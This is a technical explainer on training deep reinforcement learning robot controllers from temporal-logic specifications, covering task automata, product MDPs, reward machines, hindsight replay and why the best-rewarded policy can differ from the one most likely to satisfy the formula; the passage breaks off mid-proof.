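# Training Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers from Formal Specifications

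## What a formal specification is and where it enters training

Deep reinforcement learning trains a controller, the part of a robot or vehicle that picks the next action, by letting a neural network try actions and scoring the results. A formal specification states, in a logic with exact rules, what the machine must do and must never do, so every run of the machine either satisfies or violates it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces work combining the two back to 2014. Engineers write the task as a formula in temporal logic, a logic for the order in which things happen, and use the formula to train the controller, restrain it, or test it after training.

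Such formulas are needed because an autonomous controller has no human operator to supply its aims and limits. When a person drives a car, nobody has to write down that it should keep clear of cyclists. Deshmukh, in *A Framework for Logic-based Requirements to guide Safe Deep Learning*, gives this need as the reason for a University of Southern California project that the US National Science Foundation funded from March 2021 to February 2026 (award 2048094).

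The missing guidance can come from a reward function, from demonstrations or from a specification. A reward function gives the controller a number after each step, and its designer must choose how those numbers are set. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that moves boxes. The designer must decide how much to reward a correct move, how much to penalise a collision, and how often to give any reward along the way. They object that this mixes up two jobs, stating what the robot should accomplish and finding hints that help it learn. Demonstrations avoid the need to choose numbers, but Li notes in *Specification-Guided Imitation Learning* that they can be partial, imperfect, suboptimal, or tied to the environment they were recorded in. Deshmukh objects that controllers trained from rewards or demonstrations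 generally come with no guarantee of safe behaviour.

The warehouse robot's specification is that it must eventually reach the target and always avoid the obstacles. The specification doesn't assign numerical rewards or penalties to these outcomes, but writing the correct formula is still difficult.

### Reinforcement learning from nothing

Suppose a delivery robot moves across a floor divided into square cells. It must visit room A to collect a parcel and then visit room B, without entering region O (a stairwell, say) on the way.

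The state describes the situation on which the next step depends, which here is the robot's cell. An action is a choice the robot can make, such as "move north". Because the wheels slip, an action leads to a next state only with some probability. The states, the actions, these transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The controller is a policy, a function that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

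In the usual setting a reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each state and action, and the aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected discounted sum

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 10 contributes about 0.90 and the same reward at step 100 about 0.37.

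Reinforcement learning is used when the transition probabilities are unknown, so standard algorithms cannot use them to compute the best policy directly. The learning algorithm instead has access to a simulator or the real robot. It can reset the system to a starting state, or take one action and observe the next state. It runs the policy many times and adjusts it to favor actions that tend to be followed by larger sums of rewards.

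For a few hundred cells, the policy can be a table, but no table can hold every possible camera image or combination of joint angles. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that has many layers, hence "deep", and training adjusts the network's weights. Manganaris and colleagues note that such policies are hard to interpret, often behave poorly in situations unlike those of their training, and can fail on inputs crafted by an adversary.

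### From positions to formulas

A formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a given state. For the delivery robot, these are a ("the robot is in A"), b ("in B") and o ("in O"). The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Applying it to every state in a trajectory gives a trace, and whether a formula holds depends only on that trace. If the robot crosses an empty cell, enters A, crosses another empty cell and enters B, the trace is {}, {a}, {}, {b}.

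The labelling function is a few lines of code in a simulator, but on a real machine it may be a perception system that makes mistakes. A controller can then satisfy the formula on a trace that doesn't match what happened. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that work in this field commonly assumes the labels are available.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to Pnueli (1977), who wanted to reason about computer programs. His logic was smaller than today's: according to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), it had the single temporal operator "forever", and later logics added "next" and "until". LTL as roboticists now use it combines the ordinary connectives, not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (⇒), with four temporal operators:

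- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

"Until" is stronger than in everyday English, because ψ must eventually happen. Operators can also be nested, as in G F a, which requires the robot to visit A again and again forever, as on a patrol.

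The delivery task becomes

¬o U (a ∧ (¬o U b)).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The part ¬o U b requires the robot to reach B and to stay out of O until then. The bracket adds that the robot must be in A when this begins. The whole formula requires the robot to reach such a moment without entering O first. If the rooms do not overlap, the formula classifies traces as follows.

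| Trace | Satisfies the formula? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {}, {a}, {}, {b} | yes | A, then B, no O |
| {a}, {o}, {b} | no | O comes between A and B |
| {b}, {a}, {b} | yes | an early pass through B does no harm |
| {a}, {b}, {o} | yes | the ban on O ends with the delivery |

The last two rows may surprise the person who gave the robot its task. "Visit A and then B without entering O on the way" leaves both cases open in English, but the formula settles them. Keeping O off limits permanently requires a different formula. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) includes such a requirement in a similar task: visit A, B and C in that order, and never enter D (G ¬D).

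Small errors in notation can also change the meaning. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and print this rule as "G busy ⇒ ¬c". By the usual convention, G applies only to what directly follows it, so the printed formula requires only that, if the room stays busy forever, the robot be outside it at the first step. The rule they describe should be written as G (busy ⇒ ¬c).

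Signal temporal logic (STL), the other common choice, replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on real-valued signals ("the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least half a metre") and adds time windows to the operators ("within 60 seconds"). It also defines a number, called the robustness, that measures how clearly a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

In a stochastic environment, even a good policy may sometimes fail, so the natural score for a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that a trajectory it produces satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues define learning from a specification as finding a policy that maximizes this probability in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown.

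### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement requires that something good eventually does. The useful difference is what it takes to show a violation. In *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) gives the safety example that a voltage never exceeds a limit. A finite record that runs until the voltage goes over proves the violation. His liveness example is that every request eventually receives a response, which no finite record can refute because the response might still come.

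The safety part of the delivery formula is that the robot does not enter O before it has visited A and then B. The liveness part is that it visits A and, later, B. Every property of traces, including every LTL formula, can be split this way.

Neither part is enough alone. Computer Things, a newsletter on software, points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. That holds for the delivery robot, but hardly for a car in the fast lane, where stopping is dangerous. A robot given only the liveness part may cut through the stairwell.

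Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach B eventually" is liveness, but "reach B within 200 steps" counts as safety by the finite-record test, because any violation is visible by step 200. Much practical training relies on this, because training runs have to end.

### Why the current state is not enough

For the delivery task, a designer cannot replace the logical specification with a reward on the current state and action, because no such reward produces the same behaviour. A corridor of three cells is enough to prove this. Room A is at the left end, room B is at the right end, and the robot starts in the middle. There is no region O, and the wheels never slip.

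The obvious reward functions fail. If the designer rewards only being in B, the robot goes straight to B and never visits A. If the designer rewards being in A and being in B equally, the robot maximizes its reward by staying in either one.

Changing the reward values does not solve this problem. The robot has to go left from the middle cell on its first visit and right on its second. A deterministic policy that takes only the cell as input goes the same way every time, so it misses either B or A, and its satisfaction probability is 0. The corridor is a finite MDP, and for any finite MDP, reward r(s, a) and discount factor below 1, at least one of the highest-scoring policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state. So whatever reward of this form the designer picks, some policy with the top score fails the task on every run. A policy that chooses its direction at random in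 the middle cell would eventually visit A and then B, but some policy that always turns the same way would score at least as high.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must go to a place and come back. The right reward at a spot on the path depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, but r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, which don't include that information.

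The need for memory is not the only reason a reward can fail to capture a task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and proved that each form includes tasks that no reward on states and actions can capture. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If a reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal, action 2 must be as good as action 1 in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. The result depends on how strictly one reads "capture". If the acceptable policies only have to be better than the forbidden one, and not equally good, the designer can give action 2 a lower reward.

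*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves that LTL can express tasks that several of the others cannot, and vice versa, so logic is not the more powerful language overall. A formula only distinguishes trajectories that satisfy it from those that violate it. A delivery in twenty steps and one in two thousand both satisfy the delivery formula, so a designer who cares about speed has to add a deadline or a reward.

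The corridor problem can be solved by enlarging the state to include both the cell and the stage of the task: A still to come, B still to come, delivered, or failed. A floor of 400 cells then gives at most 1,600 states. "Middle cell, A still to come" and "middle cell, B still to come" are now different states, so an ordinary policy can go left in one and right in the other. A task automaton, a small machine built from the formula, can track the stage. Manganaris and colleagues describe the enlarged process, the product MDP, as adding the minimal memory that the task needs.

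Brozovich and colleagues learn the memory instead, because the automaton for a long formula can be enormous. They train a second network to predict from the run so far whether the specification will be satisfied, and feed its internal features to the policy. Their proof that these features can replace the automaton's state assumes that, at any given position, the chance of success differs clearly between stages of the task. This assumption fails in the corridor for an early policy that never reaches B. Its chance of success is zero both before and after it visits A, so predicting success does not require the features to distinguish the two stages.

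### Four places where the formula can act

The most direct use of a formula is to produce the reward. If the task has a fixed time limit, the training program can give a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. But a robot that has never reached A and then B by chance gets 0 every time and learns nothing. Deshmukh, in *Logical Specifications meet Learning-based Control*, reports high variance and poor convergence with such sparse rewards. Much of the research therefore focuses on rewarding partial progress, which can be measured by the stages of an automaton or the robustness of STL.

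A formula can also divide the task. The delivery formula has two legs, "reach A while avoiding O" and "reach B while avoiding O", and an engineer can train a separate policy for each. The legs are not quite independent, since the second policy has to start wherever the first leaves the robot, but the policies can be reused. *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2021) describes building policies for new tasks from a library of learned ones, with little or no further exploration.

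The specification can also enter through a filter between the policy and the motors, which compares each proposed action with the safety part of the formula and replaces any action that would lead to a violation. Belta's project does this with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe set, and tries to interfere with the learning as little as possible. A filter suits safety requirements because it can block the particular step that would violate them. It can keep the robot out of O, but that alone will not get the parcel to B.

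Finally, engineers can check the controller after training, even if they did not build it. In *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025), regulators translate safety rules into STL and test recorded runs of a mobile robot against them, treating its controller as a black box. Other methods aim to cover more than the recorded runs. For example, an article in the National Science Foundation's list of publications from Deshmukh's award uses simulations to derive probabilistic guarantees that a system satisfies an STL formula. A controller trained from the formula still needs this check because, as Deshmukh notes, theorems that connect reward to specification typically concern the optimal policy, and whether training has found that policy also has to be verified.

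## Turning a formula into an automaton that gives reward

The delivery robot needs a reward that depends on the stage of the task, and the formula ¬o U (a ∧ (¬o U b)) defines those stages. A program can turn the formula into an automaton that tracks the stages, run the automaton alongside the robot, and give a reward when the automaton enters the right state. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward to train the robot's controller.

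### From the formula to four states

A task automaton reads one label per step, the set of propositions true at that step. We build one by working out, after each label, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For example, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next step on.

While the robot crosses empty cells, the whole delivery formula still has to hold from the next step. Once it enters A, only ¬o U b remains. (Strictly, what remains is "¬o U b or the original formula", but every trace that satisfies the original also satisfies ¬o U b, so this simplifies to ¬o U b.) If the robot then enters B, nothing remains. If it enters O too early, no continuation can satisfy the formula. No other remainders come up, so the automaton has four states.

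| Automaton state | What remains | on {} | on {a} | on {b} | on {o} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A still to visit | ¬o U (a ∧ (¬o U b)) | no change | B still to visit | no change | failed |
| B still to visit | ¬o U b | no change | no change | done | failed |
| done | nothing | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| failed | cannot be satisfied | no change | no change | no change | no change |

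Software such as Spot and Owl does this translation automatically, including for formulas far too long to work out by hand.

### From the automaton to a learning algorithm

The product MDP combines the floor and the automaton. Here s is the robot's cell, u is the automaton state and m is a move. If m takes the robot from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, m), the product moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the table's entry for u and the label of s′. Every other transition has probability 0, so the automaton adds no randomness. The training program doesn't need P, because it observes the new cell, computes the label and looks up u′.

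The simplest reward is 1 for entering "done" and 0 for everything else, and the run ends at "done" or "failed". Here is a trajectory in which the robot passes through B before it has the parcel.

| Step | Label | Automaton state after reading the label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | A still to visit | – |
| 1 | {b} | A still to visit | 0 |
| 2 | {} | A still to visit | 0 |
| 3 | {a} | B still to visit | 0 |
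| 4 | {} | B still to visit | 0 |
| 5 | {b} | done | 1 |

The robot enters B at steps 1 and 5 and gets a reward only at step 5.

Any standard algorithm can now train on pairs (s, u). Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, u, m) of the discounted reward to come after move m. After each move it shifts that estimate a little towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, m′),

where the maximum runs over the next moves m′. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) adds a network that picks continuous actions such as joint torques. Both store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

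After training, the robot must run the automaton and the labelling function along with the network. The network's choice of action depends on the automaton's state u, and the automaton needs the labelling function to update that state. The policy with the most discounted reward is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### Reward machines and replayed transitions

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) start from the reward instead of from logic, developing an idea they first published in 2018. They point out that someone has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm.

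A reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and possibly some terminal states. A transition function maps the current state and label to the next state. Each state has its own reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of cell, move and next cell. In a "simple" reward machine, each transition has a fixed reward. The delivery automaton, with 1 on the transition to "done" and 0 on the others, is a simple reward machine.

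Designers can also write such a machine directly, without a formula, and can give rewards of different sizes. A machine with one state can express any ordinary reward that depends on the environment's states and actions. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the robot has visited A.

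The more useful part of the idea is that the training program, which has the whole automaton, can compute what reward a move would have earned from a different automaton state. At step 1 of the trajectory above, the robot moved from an empty cell into B and received no reward, because it still had to visit A. If only B had been left to visit, the same move would have taken the automaton to "done" and given a reward of 1. The program stores both versions, so the learner begins to learn how to finish a delivery before the robot has ever collected a parcel. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these additions counterfactual experiences, and they generate one for every non-terminal state of the automaton after every real move.

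Counterfactual experiences are valid because the physical part of the transition doesn't depend on the automaton state. If the parcel were heavy enough to change how the wheels slip, s would have to include whether the robot is carrying it. The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, DQN or DDPG, which can learn from transitions its own policy did not produce. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that table-based Q-learning with counterfactual experiences still converges to an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state.

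How much counterfactual experiences help depends on the task. They were tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, over 20 runs per method. One task was to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, DDPG with counterfactual experiences completed 9 laps on average, far more than DDPG alone. In this task, trying to reach one end often produces useful data about reaching the other.

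They then designed a task to make the method fail. The runner had to pass four markers and reach a fifth, with reward only at the last one. A runner that never reaches the fifth marker produces no rewarding transition for any automaton state, so there is nothing useful to replay. With counterfactual experiences, the runner reached the last marker in only some runs. A hierarchical method that also rewarded reaching each marker along the way did much better.

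### Tasks without an end

Now suppose the robot must patrol, visiting both A and B infinitely often and never entering O. The formula for this task is GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬o. No finite run can prove success, so the automaton can't have a "done" state and needs a different rule for accepting a run.

Under the usual rule, called the Büchi condition, the automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol, four states are again enough. The automaton waits for A, waits for B, enters "round complete" for one step, and then starts over. Any visit to O sends it to "failed" permanently. If "round complete" is the only accepting state, the automaton accepts exactly the patrols that go on forever and never enter O.

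This automaton is deterministic: the current state and the label determine the next state. Some formulas, such as FG a ("eventually stay in A forever"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Any such automaton would have to reach an accepting state during a long enough stay in A. A robot that left A each time this happened and later came back would visit accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would accept its run even though it never settled in A.

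A nondeterministic automaton can recognize FG a. It may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices among them satisfies the acceptance condition. This definition is fine when the whole trace is known, but in an MDP the choices must be made before the rest of the trace is known.

With a nondeterministic automaton, the best acceptance probability in the product MDP can be lower than the true satisfaction probability. Suppose the robot's next move takes it to A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the formula is X a ∨ X b, "next A or next B". Every trajectory satisfies this formula, so the true satisfaction probability is 1. But the automaton may split at the start into a branch that accepts only A and a branch that accepts only B. The policy must then pick a branch before the robot moves, so the best acceptance probability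 in the product MDP is 0.5.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata restrict where the choices can occur. They have an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. The only choices are ε-moves, which jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a label. After the jump, the automaton is deterministic and cannot return to the initial part. In the product MDP, each ε-move becomes an extra action for the policy.

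For FG a, jumping commits the robot to staying in A from then on. If the robot jumps and then slips out of A, the run fails. But the run is infinite, so the policy can delay the jump without penalty until the robot is somewhere it can remain. The restriction isn't enough by itself, since a badly built automaton could still force the jump before the slip in the slipping example. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that these automata suit MDPs only if they are built in a certain way. Standard translations from LTL build them this way.

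### Paying for infinitely many visits

It remains to turn "infinitely often" into numbers. The history below follows the account of Bozkurt and colleagues, who were proposing a rival scheme.

Sadigh and colleagues (2014) used deterministic Rabin automata, which can represent every LTL formula without free choices but have a more complicated acceptance rule. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair of state sets, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. They gave a positive reward in the first set and a negative reward in the second. With several pairs, or with regions where the robot can stay forever without its run being accepted, the policy with the highest reward may fail the formula even though another policy satisfies it with probability 1.

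Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) were the first to base the reward on the accepting condition of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Their method does not need the pairs, but it still has the problem with non-accepting regions.

Hahn and colleagues (2019) turned the task of visiting accepting states forever into one of reaching a goal. Each visit to an accepting state has a small probability p of ending the run with a reward. With p = 0.01, a policy that manages ten visits collects the reward about 10% of the time, and a policy that keeps visiting forever collects it with certainty. As p goes to 0, only policies that keep visiting forever still collect the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues see a weakness in the learning algorithm. Without discounting, a loop that never gives reward is consistent with any value, because each state's value only has to equal the next one's. If every estimate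 starts at 1, Q-learning never lowers the estimates in that loop.

Their own scheme gives a reward of 1 − γ_B at every visit to an accepting state and discounts the future by γ_B there. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the Büchi condition as both factors go to 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. This condition makes the discounting between accepting visits negligible.

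Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these discount factors, a patrol robot that completes a round every 20 steps forever has a value of about 0.98, measured from an accepting visit. If it completes three rounds and then falls down the stairwell, the value is about 0.03. But a robot that falls after 1,000 rounds also has a value of about 0.98, even though it violates the formula too. The theorem concerns the limit, and with any fixed pair of discount factors, a failure that comes late enough barely lowers the value.

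The test of the scheme used a floor of 20 cells, where the robot slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. The robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and avoid the unsafe ones. The automaton had 4 states, and its product with the model of the floor had 80. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot took a longer route because the shortest one carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell.

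### How a network takes in the automaton state

A table has one entry for each combination of cell, automaton state and move, but a network needs the automaton state as numbers. Numbering the states 1 to 4 would impose an order and a distance that may not exist, so the usual input is a vector with one slot per state, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for "A still to visit" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "B still to visit". The program appends this vector to the camera image's features or the joint angles, so one network can handle every stage of the task.

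The alternative is to use a separate network for each automaton state, with the current state determining which network is in use. The 2018 version of reward machines did this. Each network can be smaller because it handles only one stage. However, their training is linked, because the value of reaching A depends on how much reward the next stage's network can obtain from there.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the two designs in a simulation where a ball must touch coloured balls in a given order. The two designs performed about equally well, but the shared network was much larger than each separate one. It needed 3 layers of 1,024 units, with about 2.1 million weights between hidden layers, while each separate network had 6 layers of 64 units and about 20,000 such weights. The shared network is much simpler to program, though, and the researchers found it unclear how to combine separate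 networks with DDPG.

### Large automata

An automaton with four states is unusually small. In a second test, Bozkurt and colleagues had a robot check on a baby, return to its charger, and fetch an adult if the baby woke. Six short rules produced an automaton with 47 states, and combining it with the floor's 20 cells gave a product with 940 states.

An automaton can be much larger than the formula it comes from. If a robot must visit n rooms in any order, the automaton has to record which ones it has already visited, which takes 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten rooms. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Counterfactual experience adds further computation, because with 1,024 automaton states every real move produces about a thousand transitions to learn from. Each new proposition also doubles the number of possible labels.

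When the automaton is small enough to build, the harder problem is usually that the robot never earns anything.

### Rare rewards

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) gives a simple example of the problem. A car moving at 10 m/s brakes at a constant rate and must stop in a parking area without entering the grass behind it. Any rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² satisfies the formula, and any other rate violates it. Below 2.5 m/s², harder braking raises the discounted reward, but mostly by so little that a learner with noisy estimates of the slope can drift away from the right range.

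One remedy is to compute extra rewards from the automaton itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate how valuable each automaton state would be if the robot could trigger any label at will, and derive the extra rewards from those values. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations, which gives the same four states as the delivery task. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets 0.09 for each uneventful step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for each one after. It gets a positive reward even for stepping on a decoration, either 0.9 or 1.0, but a successful delivery gives 2. A standard theorem guarantees that these extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They sped up ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in continuous ones.

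The automaton could also direct exploration by steering the robot towards labels that lead closer to acceptance. But closeness in the automaton doesn't reflect distance on the floor plan, so the next transition towards "done" may be one label away and lie beyond the stairwell. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin warn that such hand-made hints can misguide exploration and compromise the objective.

They replace the true-or-false labels with probabilities during training instead. Each proposition has the form g(s) > 0, where g might be how far the robot is inside room A, and is assigned the probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))). A robot half a metre outside A then counts as being in A with probability 0.38. The automaton state becomes a list of probabilities, here 0.62 for "A still to visit" and 0.38 for "B still to visit", and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. A small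 step towards A now changes the reward slightly. If the physics simulator is differentiable, meaning it can compute how each action affects later states, the training program can trace that change back through the simulation to the network's weights.

They tested this on four simulated machines: a cart with a pole and robots with one, two and four legs. For the cart, the automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition gave a reward. Two algorithms that use the simulator's derivatives, SHAC and AHAC, scored above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. SAC and PPO are widely used algorithms that don't use these derivatives. SAC learned nothing useful in any of its five runs of 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of its five. On the two-legged robot, SHAC and AHAC scored above 0.9, while PPO converged to a worse policy and SAC got stuck.

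To check whether SHAC and AHAC were just better algorithms, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin also trained them with ordinary true-or-false labels. With those labels, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, which is good evidence that the softened labels matter. However, the scores are discounted returns that stand in for satisfaction probabilities, not counts of successful runs. The formula for the legged robots is also weaker than the task the paper describes, which is to accelerate and then come to a full stop. The formula only requires the forward speed to drop below zero at some later moment, so a robot can meet that part by rocking backwards once and then running on.

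The approach needs a differentiable simulator and continuous states, but hindsight experience replay needs neither. Suppose the robot sets out for A and ends up in another cell. The program stores the run again as if that cell had been the goal, so the run counts as a success. If the network takes the goal as an input, it learns from such runs how to reach places in general, including A. Counterfactual experience changes the stage of the task in a stored transition, whereas hindsight replay changes the destination.

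*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) builds on this with an algorithm, ACQL, that adds to the product state a list of the places the robot could visit next to make progress. ACQL also uses the automaton to determine what the robot must avoid at each stage. The delivery robot would have to avoid O while it still has to visit A or B, and nothing once the parcel has arrived. A second network estimates the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run, and the policy picks the most promising action among those whose estimated margin is positive.

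The experiments compared ACQL with the logical options framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, and with a reward machine that used both counterfactual experience and extra rewards. Each method was run with five random seeds and trained each policy for 5 million steps. These success rates are for a simulated four-legged robot, the most complex of the three machines tested.

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
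|---|---|---|---|
| one place, then another | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| two places in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| one place, never enter the obstacle | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| avoid the obstacle until the first place, then go to the second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| visit two places in a loop, never enter the obstacle | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the loop task, a run counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one lap in 1,000 steps, which is a much weaker requirement than looping forever. The obstacles existed only in the formula, so the robots could physically walk through them.

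With a simple moving point in place of the legged robot, logical options had a higher success rate than ACQL on both tasks without obstacles. On the task where the obstacle stops mattering after the agent reaches the first place, ACQL averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. Five runs can only produce those figures if three succeeded every time and two never did.

Hindsight replay accounts for much of the gain. Without it, ACQL's success rate over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. ACQL only works for formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle FG a.

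Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) combine hindsight replay with counterfactual experience in *Do It for HER*. They trained DDPG to control a simulated reaching arm and a car in an empty car park, with 20 runs per method. On the car-park tasks, counterfactual experience alone handled more complicated automata well, but not goals that were hard to find. The performance of hindsight replay alone varied across tasks. The combination performed best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method that learned to succeed on one of the hardest.

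### Wrong labels

All of these methods assume that the labelling function is correct, and the automaton cannot undo the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the delivery robot's camera wrongly reports room A on one step in a thousand. Over 200 steps outside A, the chance of at least one false report is about 18%. One false report moves the automaton to "B still to visit", and the robot then drives to B without the parcel and collects the full reward. If false reports are more common in some places, such as near a door that looks like A's, training will reward the policy for going there.

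Olivieri and colleagues address one source of such mistakes, the handwritten code for each proposition. In their logic, propositions are formulas about numbers and other data. For example, "the car is at point A" becomes (x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r_a², and a general-purpose solver checks at each step whether it holds. A new task then needs a new formula but no new labelling code. They restrict the logic so that the solver never has to compare values from different time steps, since such comparisons can make a formula impossible to decide. The solver's answer can still be wrong if the x and y it receives are inaccurate, and in their experiments these values came directly from the simulator.

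The softened labels of Bozkurt, Belta and Lin don't help with this either, because their probabilities depend on how far the robot is from a threshold, not on how often a sensor is wrong. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi ran a policy on a real robot arm, which had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or the table. The policy had already succeeded in all 16 of its simulated test runs. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, so the labels were right by construction. The researchers leave robots that can only partly observe their surroundings to future work.

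## When the best-rewarded controller is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula

Even with correct labels and perfect training, a controller trained on an automaton's reward can be less likely to satisfy the formula than another controller. Training maximizes the expected discounted reward, which depends on when the robot succeeds, but the person who wrote the formula wants the highest probability that it succeeds at all.

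### A gamble and a wait

Jothimurugan and colleagues show the difference in a four-state example with the formula "eventually reach the goal". The first of two actions takes the robot to the goal on the next step with probability 0.5, and otherwise to a dead end. The second takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability ε at each step. The delivery robot might have to choose in this way between a ramp where it gets stuck half the time and a very slow lift. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, and once there it stays forever.

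The first action satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. The second satisfies it with probability 1 for any ε above 0, because the chance of still waiting after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0.

A robot that reaches the goal at step t collects γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ). The first action gets it there at step 1 half the time, so its expected reward is

J₁ = γ / (2(1 − γ)).

With the second action it arrives at step 2 + k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. Summing over k gives

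J₂ = εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, J₁ is 49.5 and J₂ is about 8.9, so a learning algorithm that maximizes expected return will choose the ramp.

Setting J₁ equal to J₂ and cancelling common factors leaves 1 − γ + γε = 2γε, so the crossover is at

ε = (1 − γ)/γ.

For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.0101, or an average wait of 99 steps. If the lift takes longer than that, the gamble gets more reward. Raising γ to 0.999 is not quite enough for ε = 0.001, though 0.9991 is. The designer needs to know ε to pick the right γ, and normally doesn't. Rewarding the robot only once, on arrival, divides both scores by 100 and doesn't change the choice.

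Penalties can go wrong in a similar way. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider a robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. One path bumps a wall for a single step before reaching the goal, so it never satisfies the formula. The other path satisfies it with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the robot gets stuck against a wall forever. Suppose γ = 0.8, the reward at the goal is 1, and the robot receives a penalty r for each step in contact with a wall. If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the robot choose the second path. If p is 0.3, no penalty does, because increasing r adds more to the expected penalty for getting stuck than to the penalty for one bump. An automaton fixes this because it can apply the penalty just once, on entering "failed", but it doesn't fix the problem with the lift.

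### No reward that works in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a better-designed reward can't always fix this mismatch. For "eventually b", there is a set of states, actions and labels such that, whatever discounted reward and discount factor the designer picks, some transition probabilities make a best-rewarded policy less likely to satisfy the formula than another policy. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, so memory, which solved the corridor problem, doesn't help here.

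The proof starts from a deterministic environment where action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 leads to a waiting state that the robot never leaves. Under a correct reward, action 1 must score higher than action 2 by some gap. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half that gap.

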